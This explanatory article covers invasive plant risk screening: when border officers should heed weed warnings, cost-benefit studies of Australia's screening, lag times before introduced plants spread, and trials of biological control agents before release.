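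Assigning a probability to each score also shows how risk varies among flagged plants. The predictive value of 16 per cent is an average over all of them, and a plant that barely crosses the cut-off is less likely to become a weed than one that scores 20. An officer could reasonably give an importer the benefit of the doubt on the first plant but not on the second.

### When to heed a warning

A probability of 16 per cent isn't enough to decide whether to refuse a plant. People take an umbrella for a smaller chance of rain because carrying it is little trouble. Lonsdale recommended using decision theory to compare the harm from wrongly refusing a plant with the harm from wrongly admitting one. He had worked out a decision rule of this kind with Carey Smith and Jim Fortune in *When to ignore advice* (1999).

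In the worked example, refusing all 1,160 flagged plants avoids the damage from 180 weeds but gives up the benefits of 980 harmless plants. Refusal is the better policy only if the average weed does more than 980 ÷ 180, or about 5.4, times as much damage as the average harmless plant does good. If a harmless garden shrub is worth $100,000 to the people who would have bought it, the average weed must do more than about $544,000 of damage. Otherwise the officer should ignore the warning. With the higher false-alarm rate, the ratio rises to 2,940 ÷ 180, or about 16.

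Estimates from the United States are well above both figures. *Cost-sensitive risk assessment for invasive plants in the United States* (Springborn, Schmidt and Drake, 2011) puts the benefit of trading a new plant species at $281,000 to $410,000 and the loss from an invasive one at about $6.4 million to $9.3 million. Their version of the rule is to refuse a plant when its probability of becoming invasive exceeds the trade benefit divided by the invasion loss, or about 4 per cent. They assumed that sellers and gardeners benefit from a plant even if it later invades. Net of that benefit, an invader does about 22 times as much damage as a harmless plant is worth.

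At that ratio, an officer using a screen with 90 per cent sensitivity and a 10 per cent false-alarm rate should act on its warnings whenever the base rate is above about 0.5 per cent. With a 30 per cent false-alarm rate, the threshold rises to about 1.5 per cent. Australia's 1.7 per cent is above both thresholds, though only narrowly above the second, and the older estimate of 0.23 per cent is below both. The dispute about base rates therefore affects what an officer should do, at least when the damage is of this size.

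Springborn and colleagues showed a benefit from a screen that made many errors. They trained a statistical model on 4,953 species in a US plant database to identify weeds by their traits. With the cut-off at 4 per cent, the model caught only 59 per cent of the weeds and flagged 23 per cent of the other plants. They still estimated an average gain of $100,000 to $140,000 for each species screened, because admitting a weed cost far more than excluding a harmless plant. They thought the estimates of invasion losses most needed improvement.

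Larger damage strengthens the case for heeding warnings, but eventually it makes the screen irrelevant. The plants that pass include 8,820 harmless ones and 20 weeds, or 441 to 1. If a weed does more than 441 times as much damage as a harmless plant does good, then under the same rule an officer should refuse the passed plants as well. The screen changes decisions only when this ratio of damage to benefit is between 5.4 and 441. An officer should admit every plant below that range and refuse every plant above it. Assigning unlimited damage to a possible outcome therefore means banning every plant that has any chance of causing it.

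The average weed can also do much more damage than a typical one. Suppose that 199 of the 200 weeds would each cost $200,000 and the last would cost $200 million. If a harmless plant is worth $100,000, a typical weed costs only twice that, which would not justify refusal. But the average weed costs about $1.2 million, or 12 times the value of a harmless plant, which would. This assumes that the screen is as likely to catch the worst weed as any other. An officer who estimated damage from a few ordinary weeds would probably overlook the $200 million one.

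Some of the worst damage is permanent. In a 1992 study cited by Carey Smith, Leigh and Briggs attributed the extinction of four Australian plant species to competition from weeds and considered another 57 threatened by it. An officer can reverse a decision to refuse a grass the next year, but may not be able to remove the grass once it has been admitted. Waiting is therefore valuable when the officer could learn something in the meantime.

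For example, suppose a new pasture grass has a 16 per cent chance of becoming a weed. If harmless, it would earn graziers $1 million a year for 20 years, and if harmful, it would cause a net loss of $50 million. Because the damage is only 2.5 times the benefit, admitting the grass now is better than refusing it forever, with an expected gain of about $9 million. Now suppose a one-year trial could reliably show whether the grass was harmful. Waiting would lose one year's earnings from a harmless grass, but the expected gain would rise to about $16 million before paying for the trial. A trial costing up to about $7 million would be worthwhile, provided the harm showed up within the year.

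Caley and colleagues judged the WRA's decisions by a similar standard. They accepted that the system sometimes misclassifies plants, but found its three outcomes consistent with a high expected cost of mistakenly admitting a weed. A government that thought weeds did little damage would have reason to choose more lenient cut-offs.

### Whether Australia's screening pays

Keller, Lodge and Finnoff (2007) made the main attempt to add up the costs and benefits of screening for a whole country, in *Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits*. They modelled Australia's plant screening over periods from 10 to 500 years. They chose such long periods because people rarely manage to eradicate an invasive species, so its damage continues for a long time, whereas refusing harmless plants causes losses from the start.

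Their data came from the ornamental plant trade, a sensible starting point because escaped garden plants make up about 70 per cent of Australia's naturalised species. O'Donnell (2006), in *More aggressive import screening is cost-effective, says study*, gives the main figures in US dollars. Australia's ornamental plant industry was worth about $4 billion, of which imported plants made up about $2.5 billion. Invasive plants did just over $2 billion of damage, and screening cost less than $300,000. The model assumed that 5.4 per cent of introduced species become invasive, which is unrelated to the ratio of 5.4 in the worked example.

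Keller and his co-authors found that screening produced a net benefit under all the assumptions they considered reasonable. *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* (Beckie, Owen and colleagues, 2020) cites an economic analysis in which Australia's system became profitable within a decade and would save up to 1.8 billion Australian dollars over 50 years.

The model probably understates some of the benefits of screening. Most of the damage it counted was herbicide costs, and it left out lost recreation and the time people spend pulling weeds. Keller also used high values for the ornamental trade, which made refusing a harmless plant look more costly than it probably was. More recent estimates of the damage are higher. *Annual Costs of Weeds in Australia* (2020) puts the total at nearly 5 billion Australian dollars a year, mostly for weed control in crops and for lost grain, beef and wool,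 although nobody had collected new evidence on livestock losses for 14 years.

Other choices may have made screening look better than it is. The base rate of 5.4 per cent is about three times the share of introduced plants that Australian law lists as noxious. With 90 per cent sensitivity and a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, raising the base rate from 2 to 5.4 per cent cuts the damage ratio needed to justify refusal from 5.4 to 1.9. Welsh, Turner and colleagues (2021) point out in *Approaches for estimating benefits and costs of interventions in plant biosecurity* that simply adding up damage can also overstate losses over long periods, because farmers and markets adjust. If a new weed reduces a farmer's wheat harvest, the farmer may switch to another crop, and the loss is then smaller than the value of the missing wheat.

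The model did not cover agricultural plants, so its result for garden plants may not hold for imports like the officer's pasture grass. A gardener who can't buy one shrub will usually buy another, but a grazier may have no substitute for a grass that survives drought. A pasture grass can also do more damage than most garden plants. Annual ryegrass came to Australia as a pasture plant and is now the most important weed in the country's field crops, according to Beckie and colleagues.

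Similar calculations favour screening animals. Springborn, Romagosa and Keller (2011), in *The value of nonindigenous species risk assessment in international trade*, studied imports to the United States and corrected for non-random sampling of species in their data. They estimated a net benefit of about $54,000 to $141,000 per species for reptiles and amphibians, assuming that those that establish do moderate damage (as reported in UC Davis' *Risk assessments to block invasive wildlife pay off, study shows*).

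### Hulme's objection and the replies

In *Weed risk assessment*, Hulme (2012) asked whether the practice was "a way forward or a waste of time". He reviewed statistical models, scoring systems like the WRA and unaided expert judgement. With all three, it is hard to measure harm objectively and to predict how a plant will behave in a complicated environment, and the people who use them have biases. His most serious criticism was that the base rate of weeds among introduced plants is so low that the usual level of accuracy is not good enough, even after counting the costs and benefits of each decision.

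Hulme accepted that identifying and banning a weed is probably worth more than the assessment costs. He questioned how often that happens and how many harmless plants are banned as well. He also suspected that even an improved questionnaire might predict no better than checking whether a plant has invaded elsewhere and whether the climate suits it.

Lodge, Simonin and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Analysis and Bioeconomics of Invasive Species to Inform Policy and Management*, responded to the general worry about base rates. They agreed that false alarms usually outnumber misses, but argued that screening still pays under two conditions, which they thought were likely to be generally true. The first is that adding another species hardly increases the trade's total value, because lack of choice isn't what limits how much people spend on plants or pets. The second is that the damage from each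 invasive species is extremely high compared with the benefit from each traded one.

Both conditions seem plausible for garden plants and pets, and if they hold, a low predictive value is only a weak objection to screening. They are less likely to hold for crops and fodder plants, because one new species can be worth a great deal to farmers. Hulme's conclusion would also be right for any group of plants with a low enough base rate, which is below 0.5 per cent given the American damage figures and the more accurate screen. His argument is therefore stronger against screening some kinds of plant than against screening in general.

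His suspicion about the two facts has some support, although the evidence strengthens the case for quick screening as much as it weakens the case for long questionnaires. Lodge and colleagues describe an unpublished test by Keller on 154 non-native freshwater fish introduced to the continental United States. Keller used only the climate match and each species' record of establishing elsewhere to work out what a screen would have predicted when each fish was first recorded there. It would have flagged 74 per cent of the fish that went on to have major impacts and 62 per cent of those with minor ones, along with 22 per cent of the fish that established without any impact and 16 per cent of those that failed to establish. The screen falls well short of 90 per cent sensitivity, but it takes much less work than answering 49 questions.

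*Weed risk assessment* recommends planning for several possible futures instead of relying on prediction, and spending more on finding and managing weeds early. Surveyors can cover ground quickly, and many weeds spend a long time in the wild before they spread, so there is often time to find them. Early detection would also catch plants already in the country, which border screening can't do. Australia has had at least one such success. Farmers there began growing the shrub *Kochia scoparia* as fodder in 1990, and Beckie and colleagues report that Australia later eradicated it, although in North America it is one of the fastest-spreading introduced plants.

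Keller's model is based on the opposite experience, that people rarely eradicate an established invader. If they could usually do so at low cost, admitting a weed would be a much smaller mistake, and it would make sense to admit more plants. Lodge and colleagues consider later control harder and more expensive than prevention, and recommend early detection as well as screening at the border. Because 20 weeds pass the screen in the worked example, a government has a reason to pay for both.

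## Dated records of how long harm takes to appear

The one-year trial in the example was worthwhile only if a harmful grass would do its harm within the year. Ecologists use old records to estimate how likely that is. Planting lists from nurseries and botanic gardens give the year somebody first grew a plant in a region. Floras, the published catalogues of a region's plants, give a date by which it was growing wild. Herbaria keep pressed specimens labelled with the place and date of collection, so a researcher can count the specimens from each year and look for when the number starts to rise sharply.

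Ecologists disagree about which two of these dates to measure the lag between. Brändle and Brandl (2012), in *The time lag between introduction and escape from cultivation of alien woody plant species*, write that most researchers count from a plant's first appearance outside cultivation to the start of rapid spread. Others count from its introduction to its first appearance in the wild. A shrub that stays in gardens for 150 years and spreads rapidly as soon as it escapes has no lag by the first method and a lag of 150 years by the second. Neither method measures harm, which people may notice only later.

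### Trees and shrubs around Berlin

The German botanist Ingo Kowarik made the best-known early estimates of the time from first planting to first spread, an average of 170 years for trees and 131 for shrubs. His plants were growing in Berlin and the surrounding state of Brandenburg, although Daehler (2009), in *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants*, quotes the averages as figures for Europe. Kowarik (1995), in *Sind nichteinheimische Pflanzenarten ein Problem für den Naturschutz?* (roughly, "Are non-native plants a problem for conservation?"), gives a combined average of 147 years for 184 species, but the times varied widely. In Brändle and Brandl's list of 53 species from the same data, black cherry escaped after 29 years, box elder after 183 and peach after 415.

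Those averages cover only the plants that escaped. Gardeners and foresters grow about 3,150 non-native woody species in Germany, and 210 of them, or 7 per cent, began to spread around Berlin between 1780 and 1990. Some of the others may still escape, with longer lags than any Kowarik could count. A recently introduced plant that has already escaped can only have had a short lag. Brändle and Brandl found, as they expected, that plants with a longer history in the region had longer lags.

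Kowarik expected more escapes. He suggested that it might only be a matter of time before the foxglove tree, *Paulownia tomentosa*, spread in Berlin, as it already had in warmer parts of Germany. Before his paper was published, he added a footnote reporting the first one growing wild in the city, found against a house wall in Friedrichstrasse in October 1995.

Of the 182 woody species that had begun to spread within Berlin, 16 per cent had died out again, 53 per cent were still casuals, and only 31 per cent had established permanently. Kowarik considered very few of the common species a conservation problem. The main ones were black cherry, which had the shortest lag on Brändle and Brandl's list, and black locust, which took 152 years to escape.

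### How records create false lags

Good planting lists exist for few places, so most later researchers have used herbarium specimens. A common method is to plot the running total of specimens against time and look for a bend. Aikio, Duncan and Hulme (2010), in *Lag-phases in alien plant invasions*, did this for 105 weeds in New Zealand, fitting one line to the lag and a separate curve to the later growth. Nearly all the weeds had a lag, which averaged about 20 to 30 years, and only 4 per cent had one longer than 40 years. Scotch broom had one of the longest lags, at 97 years, according to Enviweb's *New method estimates time lag in spread of invasive species*. Larkin (2012) applied the same method to the American Midwest and found lags in 77 per cent of cases.

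But a graph can bend even if the plant's growth rate never changes. Suppose a weed covers one hectare and doubles its area every five years. It will cover 64 hectares after 30 years and 4,096 after 60. On an ordinary graph the first 30 years look almost flat, and someone could easily mistake them for a lag.

Changes in how much people collect can also produce a bend. Few botanists were working when many of today's invaders arrived, so a plant could spread for decades before anyone collected a specimen. Once people recognise a plant as a threat, they look for it and collect more of it.

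Running totals also have a statistical flaw, which Hyndman, Mesgaran and Cousens, in *Statistical issues with using herbarium data for the estimation of invasion lag-phases*, set out to correct. Each year's total includes every earlier year's total, along with its errors. Ordinary regression assumes that the errors are independent, so it can make a chance bend look statistically significant. Hyndman and his co-authors instead modelled the number of specimens collected in each separate year:

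expected specimens in year *t* = *N*(*t*) × e^*f*(*t*)

Here *N*(*t*) is the number of specimens of all alien plants that botanists collected in year *t*, which adjusts for changes in how much they collected. The function *f*(*t*) represents how common the plant is in the collections after that adjustment. The plant has a lag if *f*(*t*) stays flat until some year and then rises.

With this method, they found lags in 28 per cent of the New Zealand cases, compared with at least 95 per cent in the original analysis of the same records. For the Midwest, the share fell from 77 to 40 per cent. Aikio and colleagues had also corrected for collecting effort, so the difference probably comes mainly from the running totals and the growth curves fitted to them.

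Some of the remaining lags are also doubtful. The estimate of a 92-year lag for Yorkshire fog, a pasture grass, on New Zealand's South Island depended on a gap of more than six decades in which nobody had collected it. The lag disappeared when Hyndman and colleagues treated the years without specimens as missing data instead of evidence that the grass was rare. Sea rocket, a seashore plant, was probably already spreading quickly along the Australian coast during its 52-year lag, because botanists collected it in Western Australia, South Australia and Victoria in those years.

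Poor records can also hide real lags or make them look too short. South African botanists first collected serrated tussock in 1952, although farmers had known the grass since before 1930. Measuring the lag from that specimen would leave out more than 20 years. Many of the series had so few specimens that no method could detect a short lag.

Better records did not support a suspected lag in the spread of Sahara mustard. Botanists first collected it in California in 1927, and some later described a sudden boom in the 1980s. Winkler, Chapin and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple introductions and population structure during the rapid expansion of the invasive Sahara mustard*, compiled 2,915 records and found that it had spread at a fairly constant rate since its arrival. They too used running totals, so the very close fit they report is weaker evidence than it looks, but the records showed no sign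 of a long quiet period.

### Lags in nine regions

*Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase while they explore suitable climates* (Robeck, Essl and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study and uses the improved method. It analysed 3,505 naturalised plant species in nine regions, including Australia, Japan, Madagascar, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Many species occurred in several regions, which gave 5,711 separate histories. Each history started with the first herbarium record, and the lag ended when the plant began to make up a growing share of the specimens.

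They found a lag in 1,998 of the histories, or 35 per cent. The lags averaged 40 years according to the abstract. The results table gives 37.7 years, apparently a simple average of the nine regional figures. The reported median was 34 years. Sycamore had the longest lag, 320 years from its first British record in 1613. Lags of more than a century made up 13 per cent of the total in the United Kingdom, 9 per cent in Australia and 5 per cent in the United States. The British figure may be high partly because British records go back furthest.

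Robeck and colleagues also compared the same species across regions. Of the 1,292 species that had naturalised in more than one region, 12 per cent had a lag in every region, 30 per cent had none in any, and 58 per cent had a lag in some regions but not others. For most species, then, whether a lag occurs seems to depend more on the region than on the plant.

A simple calculation supports this. Suppose every history had a 35 per cent chance of a lag, regardless of species. Of the species found in two regions, 12 per cent would then have a lag in both, 42 per cent in neither and 46 per cent in only one. Of those found in three regions, 4 per cent would have a lag in all three, 27 per cent in none and 68 per cent in one or two. The real figures are fairly close to these, so knowing that a plant had a lag in one country is little help in predicting whether it will have one in another. Some of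 the variation could also come from sparse records, since a lag that is obvious in a large British collection might be undetectable in a small one from Madagascar.

A plant's traits helped only a little in predicting lags. Among self-fertilising plants, annuals were less likely than perennials to have a lag, and perennials made up 63 per cent of the species with lags longer than a century. None of the traits tested predicted how long a lag would last.

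These results make a long record without spread, which screeners like to have, less reassuring than it seems. A plant that has not spread in one country for forty years could start spreading there the next year, or spread immediately in another country.

### Dated plantings in Hawai'i

Daehler had exact planting dates and reports from people who looked for escapes, which few other researchers have had. From 1919, the botanist Harold Lyon planted hundreds of introduced species in a valley near Honolulu to find trees that could restore damaged forest. He usually planted between 6 and 30 of each and, after some early weeding, mostly left them alone. Until 1950, Lyon and his grounds manager reported each year which species were escaping. Arboretum staff continued to note escapes, and Daehler helped to survey the site in 2006.

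Twenty-three of the species later became pests. The 21 woody ones took an average of 14 years to produce their first wild seedlings, and the two herbaceous ones took 4 and 6 years. The longest lag was 22 years, although the records would have shown a pest starting to spread as late as 89 years after planting.

Daehler's figures don't quite fit his conclusion that all the pests had begun to spread within a few years of reaching maturity. Strawberry guava can reproduce in Hawai'i after three or four years, but nobody recorded it escaping until 18 years after planting. Sixteen of the 23 escapes date from 1937 to 1943, possibly because the observers searched harder in those years or because something in the valley changed.

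Several differences between the studies help explain why Daehler's lags are about a tenth as long as Kowarik's. Plants in Hawai'i grow all year, whereas many of the species with long lags in Germany were adapted to warmer places. Lyon planted his species within a few hundred metres of natural or semi-natural vegetation, while a tree in a Berlin park may have had nowhere suitable to seed. Lyon also looked for seedlings every year, but a German botanist might not have recorded an escape until the next flora came out decades later.

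The 66 years without a new escape may also partly reflect how Daehler chose the species. He studied plants that people already regarded as pests, and a plant that first escaped in 1995 would have had little time to become a pest.

| Study | Place | Lag counted from | Lag ends with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kowarik | Berlin and Brandenburg | First planting | First spread | Average 147 years |
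| Aikio and colleagues | New Zealand | First specimen | Bend in the running total | Nearly all species; about 20–30 years |
| Hyndman and colleagues | New Zealand, same records | First specimen | Rise in yearly share of specimens | 28% of cases; average 25 years |
| Robeck and colleagues | Nine regions | First specimen | Rise in yearly share of specimens | 35% of cases; average 40 years |
| Daehler | Honolulu | First planting | First wild seedlings | Average 14 years for woody plants |

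The Hawaiian lags are the most accurately dated, but they come from 23 species in one valley. Robeck and colleagues' estimate covers far more plants and places, but it leaves out any years a plant spent in gardens before someone collected it.

### Why a plant starts to spread late

The simplest cause of a lag is slow population growth. A tree that takes eight years to flower produces few generations in half a century. A few scattered plants may also set little seed because pollen seldom travels between them, an example of an Allee effect. Daehler cites an experiment in which Memmott and colleagues released insect populations of different sizes. The smaller ones took longer to reach a given number, but all grew exponentially. Much of what looks like a lag could be ordinary growth from a small population.

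A plant may also fail to spread because it lacks an animal to pollinate it or carry its seeds. A fig can't set seed without the wasp that pollinates it, so it can grow harmlessly in gardens until somebody brings in the wasp. Hyndman and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Lenda and colleagues of a non-native walnut in Europe that became invasive after a seed-carrying animal grew more common and people abandoned farmland.

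Some plants may need time to adapt before they escape. In theory, plants with extra sets of chromosomes can form new gene combinations faster, so Brändle and Brandl tested whether such plants among their 53 woody species escaped sooner. They did, but only 12 of the 53 had extra sets, and such plants often tolerate a wider range of conditions, so they may not have needed to adapt. If adaptation caused the lags, trees should also have taken longer than shrubs, because their generations are longer. Brändle and Brandl found no significant difference between the two after allowing for the time since introduction and other factors.

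A plant's environment can change even when the plant does not. Kowarik thought that warming and wartime bombing had helped many of Berlin's escaped plants. The climate had warmed since the mid-nineteenth century, and the growing city added its own heat. The bombing then left large areas of open ground with few competing plants. Changes in farming or in how often an area burns can have similar effects.

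Finally, a species may spread late because people first plant it where the climate barely suits it, and its seeds take time to reach somewhere better. Robeck and colleagues tested this on 553 histories with enough records during and after the lag. In 81 per cent of them, the average climate where the plant grew shifted significantly when it began to expand, usually towards colder conditions. On average, 44 per cent of the later records fell outside the range of climates the plant had occupied during the lag.

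Any spreading plant will meet new climates, so the shift could be a result of the expansion instead of its cause. To check, Robeck and colleagues split the histories without lags at random points. The climate shifted less across those splits than it did at the end of a real lag, which is good evidence that climate plays some role. But they couldn't rule out gaps in the records as an explanation. The shift was smaller for plants with more records from the lag period, as it would be if botanists had missed part of the early range.

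The cause of a lag affects whether watching for longer would help. If a population is just growing slowly, longer observation will eventually show it spreading. But even a century of observation wouldn't show what will happen to a fig that lacks the wasp that pollinates it once that wasp arrives.

### Invasion debt and sleeper populations

If plants often spread decades after they arrive, some of the invasions caused by past trade have yet to appear. Essl, Dullinger and colleagues (2011) called this an invasion debt. In *Socioeconomic legacy yields an invasion debt*, they compared the number of established alien species in 28 European countries, across groups including plants, fungi, insects, fish and birds, with measures of each country's economic activity in 1900 and 2000. Overall, the 1900 figures explained today's numbers better than the 2000 figures did. Birds and insects were more closely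 linked to recent activity, which makes sense because they disperse easily.

Comparisons between countries can't prove that the delay comes from lags in spread. A country that was rich in 1900 may also have better museums and more botanists today, and so have found more of its alien species. *Capacity of countries to reduce biological invasions*, a later study, provides some support for a delay, because past levels of trade and governance explained recent numbers of alien species better than current levels did. But its trade and governance data went back only to 1996, so it can't confirm a delay of a century.

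Stopping imports would not remove the debt, because the plants are already in the country. If a plant's population stays small and local until conditions allow it to spread, ecologists call the plant a sleeper weed or the population a sleeper population. These plants are difficult to manage because an invader is easiest to control while its population is small, which is also when people are least likely to notice it (Osunkoya 2021).

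New Zealand's Department of Conservation is trying to identify these plants in advance. Its web page *Weed risk assessment*, updated in August 2026, describes a forthcoming ranking of possible future weeds. The ranking combines how well a region's projected climate for 2070 suits a plant, how many publications describe the plant as a weed, and how many records of it exist worldwide. The climate projection could pick out plants that warming will help. But a little-known plant will have few publications and records, so it could rank low even if it is dangerous.

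*Dark invasions as cryptic components of biological invasions*, a 2026 preprint by Sun, Everts and colleagues, groups sleeper populations with other risks that official lists leave out. It describes six sources of uncertainty that can compound one another: what a species is, where it came from, whether anyone has detected it, when it will spread, what damage it does and whether the law covers it. In North America, an introduced form of common reed was already spreading long before anyone recognised the invasion, because native reeds belong to the same species. Genetic tests eventually told them apart.

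Sun and colleagues warn against treating a lack of evidence in a database as evidence that a species is safe. This is sound advice, especially as they report that only about 10 per cent of non-native species have documented ecological impacts. But they don't estimate how many of the undocumented species are harmful, and most of them may well be harmless. A manager who treated every plant with no documented impact as a sleeper would have thousands of plants to control and no way to choose among them.

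### How much a few quiet years can reveal

Suppose that lags follow an exponential distribution, which means that a plant that hasn't yet spread has the same chance of starting every year. If the average lag is *m* years, the share of lags that end within *t* years is:

share revealed = 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

With an average delay of 40 years, five years of watching would reveal 1 − e^(−0.125), or about 12 per cent. The table gives the result for three of the averages above.

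| Years of watching | Average lag 14 years | Average lag 40 years | Average lag 147 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 30% | 12% | 3% |
| 10 | 51% | 22% | 7% |
| 30 | 88% | 53% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 92% | 49% |

The exponential curve is only an illustration, and it probably overstates how much a short trial would catch. A tree can't spread before it is old enough to seed, so very short lags should be rare. *Time lags and the invasion debt in plant naturalisations* predicts that lags between introduction and naturalisation will instead cluster around a single peak, and finds support for this in introduction and naturalisation dates. The Hawaiian pests fit that prediction. Four of the 23 (17 per cent) had escaped within five years, eight within ten, and all by the twenty-second year, so a ten-year trial in that valley would have missed most of them.

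The 12 per cent also applies only to plants that have a lag. Robeck and colleagues detected no lag in about two-thirds of their histories. If all those plants showed up at once, which is a generous assumption, five years of watching would still miss about 31 per cent of the total, and 30 years would miss about 17 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to anything watched for much less time than its usual lag, which may include AI-written code, since most of it is very new.

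Short records also affect retrospective tests of screening systems, because testers need plants they can call harmless. Conser, Seebacher and colleagues (2015), in *The Development of a Plant Risk Evaluation (PRE) Tool*, tested a 19-question screen for garden plants in California. They counted a plant as non-invasive if people had grown it there for at least 30 years with no record of escape. The screen accepted 97 per cent of these plants and held the only other one, the golden rain tree, for further evaluation. Conser and colleagues counted that as an error in their stricter calculation, although the tree has become invasive in Texas and Florida and may yet do so in California.

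Whether 30 years is long enough depends on the place. In Lyon's valley, the rule would have mislabelled none of the 23 pests. Around Berlin, only one of Brändle and Brandl's 53 species escaped within 30 years: black cherry, which took 29. A tester there would have recorded the other 52, including black locust, as plants that don't escape.

Suppose that a country had admitted all 10,000 proposed plants from the earlier example, that 200 would eventually become weeds, and that their lags averaged 40 years. After 30 years, about 94 of the 200 would not yet have become weeds, and a tester would count them as harmless. They would make up only 1 per cent of the plants counted as harmless, so they would distort the test only slightly. With the same screen as before, the measured false-alarm rate would be 10.8 per cent instead of 10.

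The predictive value changes much more. The screen flags 1,160 plants, including 180 future weeds, but only about 95 of those weeds would have spread by the time of the test. The tester would report a predictive value of 8 per cent when the true figure is 16 per cent. The measured base rate would also be about half its true value, so an officer relying on it would be too ready to ignore a warning.

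The effect on sensitivity is harder to work out, because the tester can measure sensitivity only on weeds that have already spread. Early spreaders may be easy to flag because they have obvious weedy traits, such as fast growth and plentiful seed. If late spreaders lack those traits, a screen that catches 90 per cent of known weeds will catch a smaller share of those yet to spread.

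## Trials before release and indirect effects

Nobody can wait decades to decide on every import, so the main alternative is to test a candidate before release. The most thorough tests are in biological control, where researchers release an insect, mite or fungus, usually from a pest's home range, to attack the pest. In 1888 the entomologist Albert Koebele went to Australia to find an enemy of the cottony cushion scale, an insect that was devastating California's young citrus industry. He found a beetle that ended the outbreak within months of release, according to Undark's *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?* (2025). Some later releases did serious damage. A predatory snail introduced to Hawai'i in the 1950s drove some native snails to extinction.

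A control agent has to survive and spread to work, so a mistake is often permanent. In the United States, testing and permits for one agent now take three to 15 years and cost $1 million to $2 million. By comparison, the reading for an Australian weed assessment should take a day or less.

### How researchers test an insect's diet

Suppose researchers want to release a leaf beetle to control a weed. They first find out what the beetle eats in its native range, using published records and surveys of the weed and its relatives there. If the beetle is found on many kinds of plant, they will probably look for a different beetle.

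They then list the plants to test, starting with the weed's closest relatives and moving through its genus and family to more distant plants. Specialised insects find and accept their food by traits such as its chemistry, which related plants are likely to share. The researchers also add crops, plants native to the release region and any other plants chemically similar to the weed.

In a no-choice test, researchers shut beetles in a cage with a plant other than the target weed and nothing else to eat. They record whether the beetles feed and lay eggs, and whether the larvae grow into adults. Hungry beetles may accept a plant they would ignore outdoors, so this test tends to exaggerate the risk. A choice test puts the weed in the cage as well and shows which plant the beetles prefer. It can understate the risk, because beetles in the field may emerge when the weed has no suitable leaves or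 seeds and only other plants are available.

Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, points out that insects generally accept many more plants in a laboratory than they use in the field, so officials who rely on cage tests may reject safe biological control agents. Field evidence from the insects' home range can help. Three beetles that South African researchers wanted to release against invasive nightshades also developed on eggplant in the laboratory. But none had ever been recorded as an eggplant pest in its home range, and this helped persuade the authorities to allow the release. One of the beetles is now abundant and heavily damages its target weed. The only known attack on eggplant was in one private vegetable patch.

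In the United States, researchers send their results and an environmental assessment to USDA APHIS. The agency consults other agencies, Native American communities, the public, and a panel of government and academic scientists, then decides whether and where to allow the release.

### What happened after release

*How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) collects the known cases of weed-control agents attacking native or useful plants in the field. Of 457 agents released by 2008, 60 (13 per cent) had attacked such plants. Many agents were released in several countries or against several weeds. When each release is counted separately, 122 of 1,517 (8 per cent) led to an attack.

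Most attacks did little lasting harm. Of 132 distinct cases, 14 per cent were brief damage by swarms that had run out of weeds to eat. Another 44 per cent were spillover, in which insects living on the weed also fed on related plants nearby but couldn't maintain a population on them. In 33 per cent, the agent could live on the other plant indefinitely. Suckling and Sforza (2014) used a different classification in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* and found no known significant harm to other plants from more than 99 per cent of 512 agents.

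The record improved as testing became stricter. Until 1960, researchers either did no testing or mainly checked that an agent wouldn't eat crops. Over the next three decades they tested more relatives of the weed, though usually ones from its home range. They began testing more plants native to the place of release only around 1990.

| Results from Hinz and colleagues | Released up to 1960 | Released 1991–2008 |
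|---|---|---|
| Agents that attacked other plants | 18.2% | 9.9% |
| Releases that led to an attack | 14.8% | 5.3% |
| Agents able to live on another plant indefinitely | 12% | 1% |

The fall in the share of agents narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the other two declines were clear. Hinz and colleagues attribute the declines to better testing, stricter regulation or both. Newer agents have also had less time to be seen attacking non-target species, so their harm may be undercounted if it is slow to appear. The same caution applies to a later figure from Hinz, reported by Undark, of about 5 per cent for agents released between 2009 and 2016.

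Few countries look systematically for attacks on other plants, so the true rates are probably higher. New Zealand has perhaps the most thorough surveys. Researchers there had surveyed 33 of the 50 agents released and found that eight had attacked other plants, which is 24 per cent of those surveyed and 16 per cent of those released.

Hinz and colleagues judged that 70 of the 132 cases (53 per cent) were predictable from what researchers knew before release. Of the other 62, 58 involved plants that nobody had tested. Researchers could therefore have predicted about half of all the attacks, but roughly 70 out of 74 (95 per cent) of those on plants they had tested. Both figures leave out the agents that officials refused to release, so neither is a true sensitivity. In 21 of the 70 predictable cases, researchers expected less damage than occurred. Still, the main weakness was the choice of plants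 to test, and this has improved. Among releases from 1991 to 2008, the predictable share of cases rose to 70 per cent.

A warning can prevent harm only if somebody acts on it. European surveys had found the thistle-feeding weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* on several genera of thistles, but North American rules in the 1960s did not require tests on native plants. Researchers tested the weevil on only one native thistle of the genus *Cirsium*, and they checked only whether adults would feed on it. The weevil now attacks Pitcher's thistle, a threatened species, and population models predict that it will hasten the plant's decline. Testers can also consider too small an area. A moth released on Caribbean islands in 1957 later reached Florida, where it threatens rare native cacti.

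Agents attacked a plant that researchers had tested and judged safe in only four cases. Researchers had run only choice tests on two of the agents, a seed beetle and a gall wasp. The third was a pod-mining moth. They tested one population of it and released another, and its active season didn't match the weed's. The fourth was a leaf beetle that fed on sunflowers when the weed's pollen landed on them. None of the four did significant harm, but each attack depended on a condition that the cage tests had left out.

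Stricter testing can also keep out useful agents. Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues, in *Successes We May Not Have Had*, reviewed five successful agents in the United States and found that tests had generally predicted or overestimated the risk to other plants. They concluded that officials would probably approve none of the five today. Refusing an agent leaves the pest in place, which can do more harm than releasing the agent. In 2005 a gall wasp reached Hawai'i and began killing the native wiliwili tree. Three years later, researchers released another wasp whose young eat the gall wasps. Mark Wright, an entomologist at the University of Hawaii, told Undark that the tree might otherwise be extinct by now.

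### Gall flies, mice and hantavirus

A biological control agent can do harm even if it eats only its target. In the early 1970s, researchers introduced two species of gall fly to North America to control spotted knapweed, a Eurasian plant that invades dry grassland in the west. The flies lay eggs in young flower heads. The plant then forms woody galls around the larvae and produces fewer seeds. Three decades later, the flies were still living only on their intended hosts.

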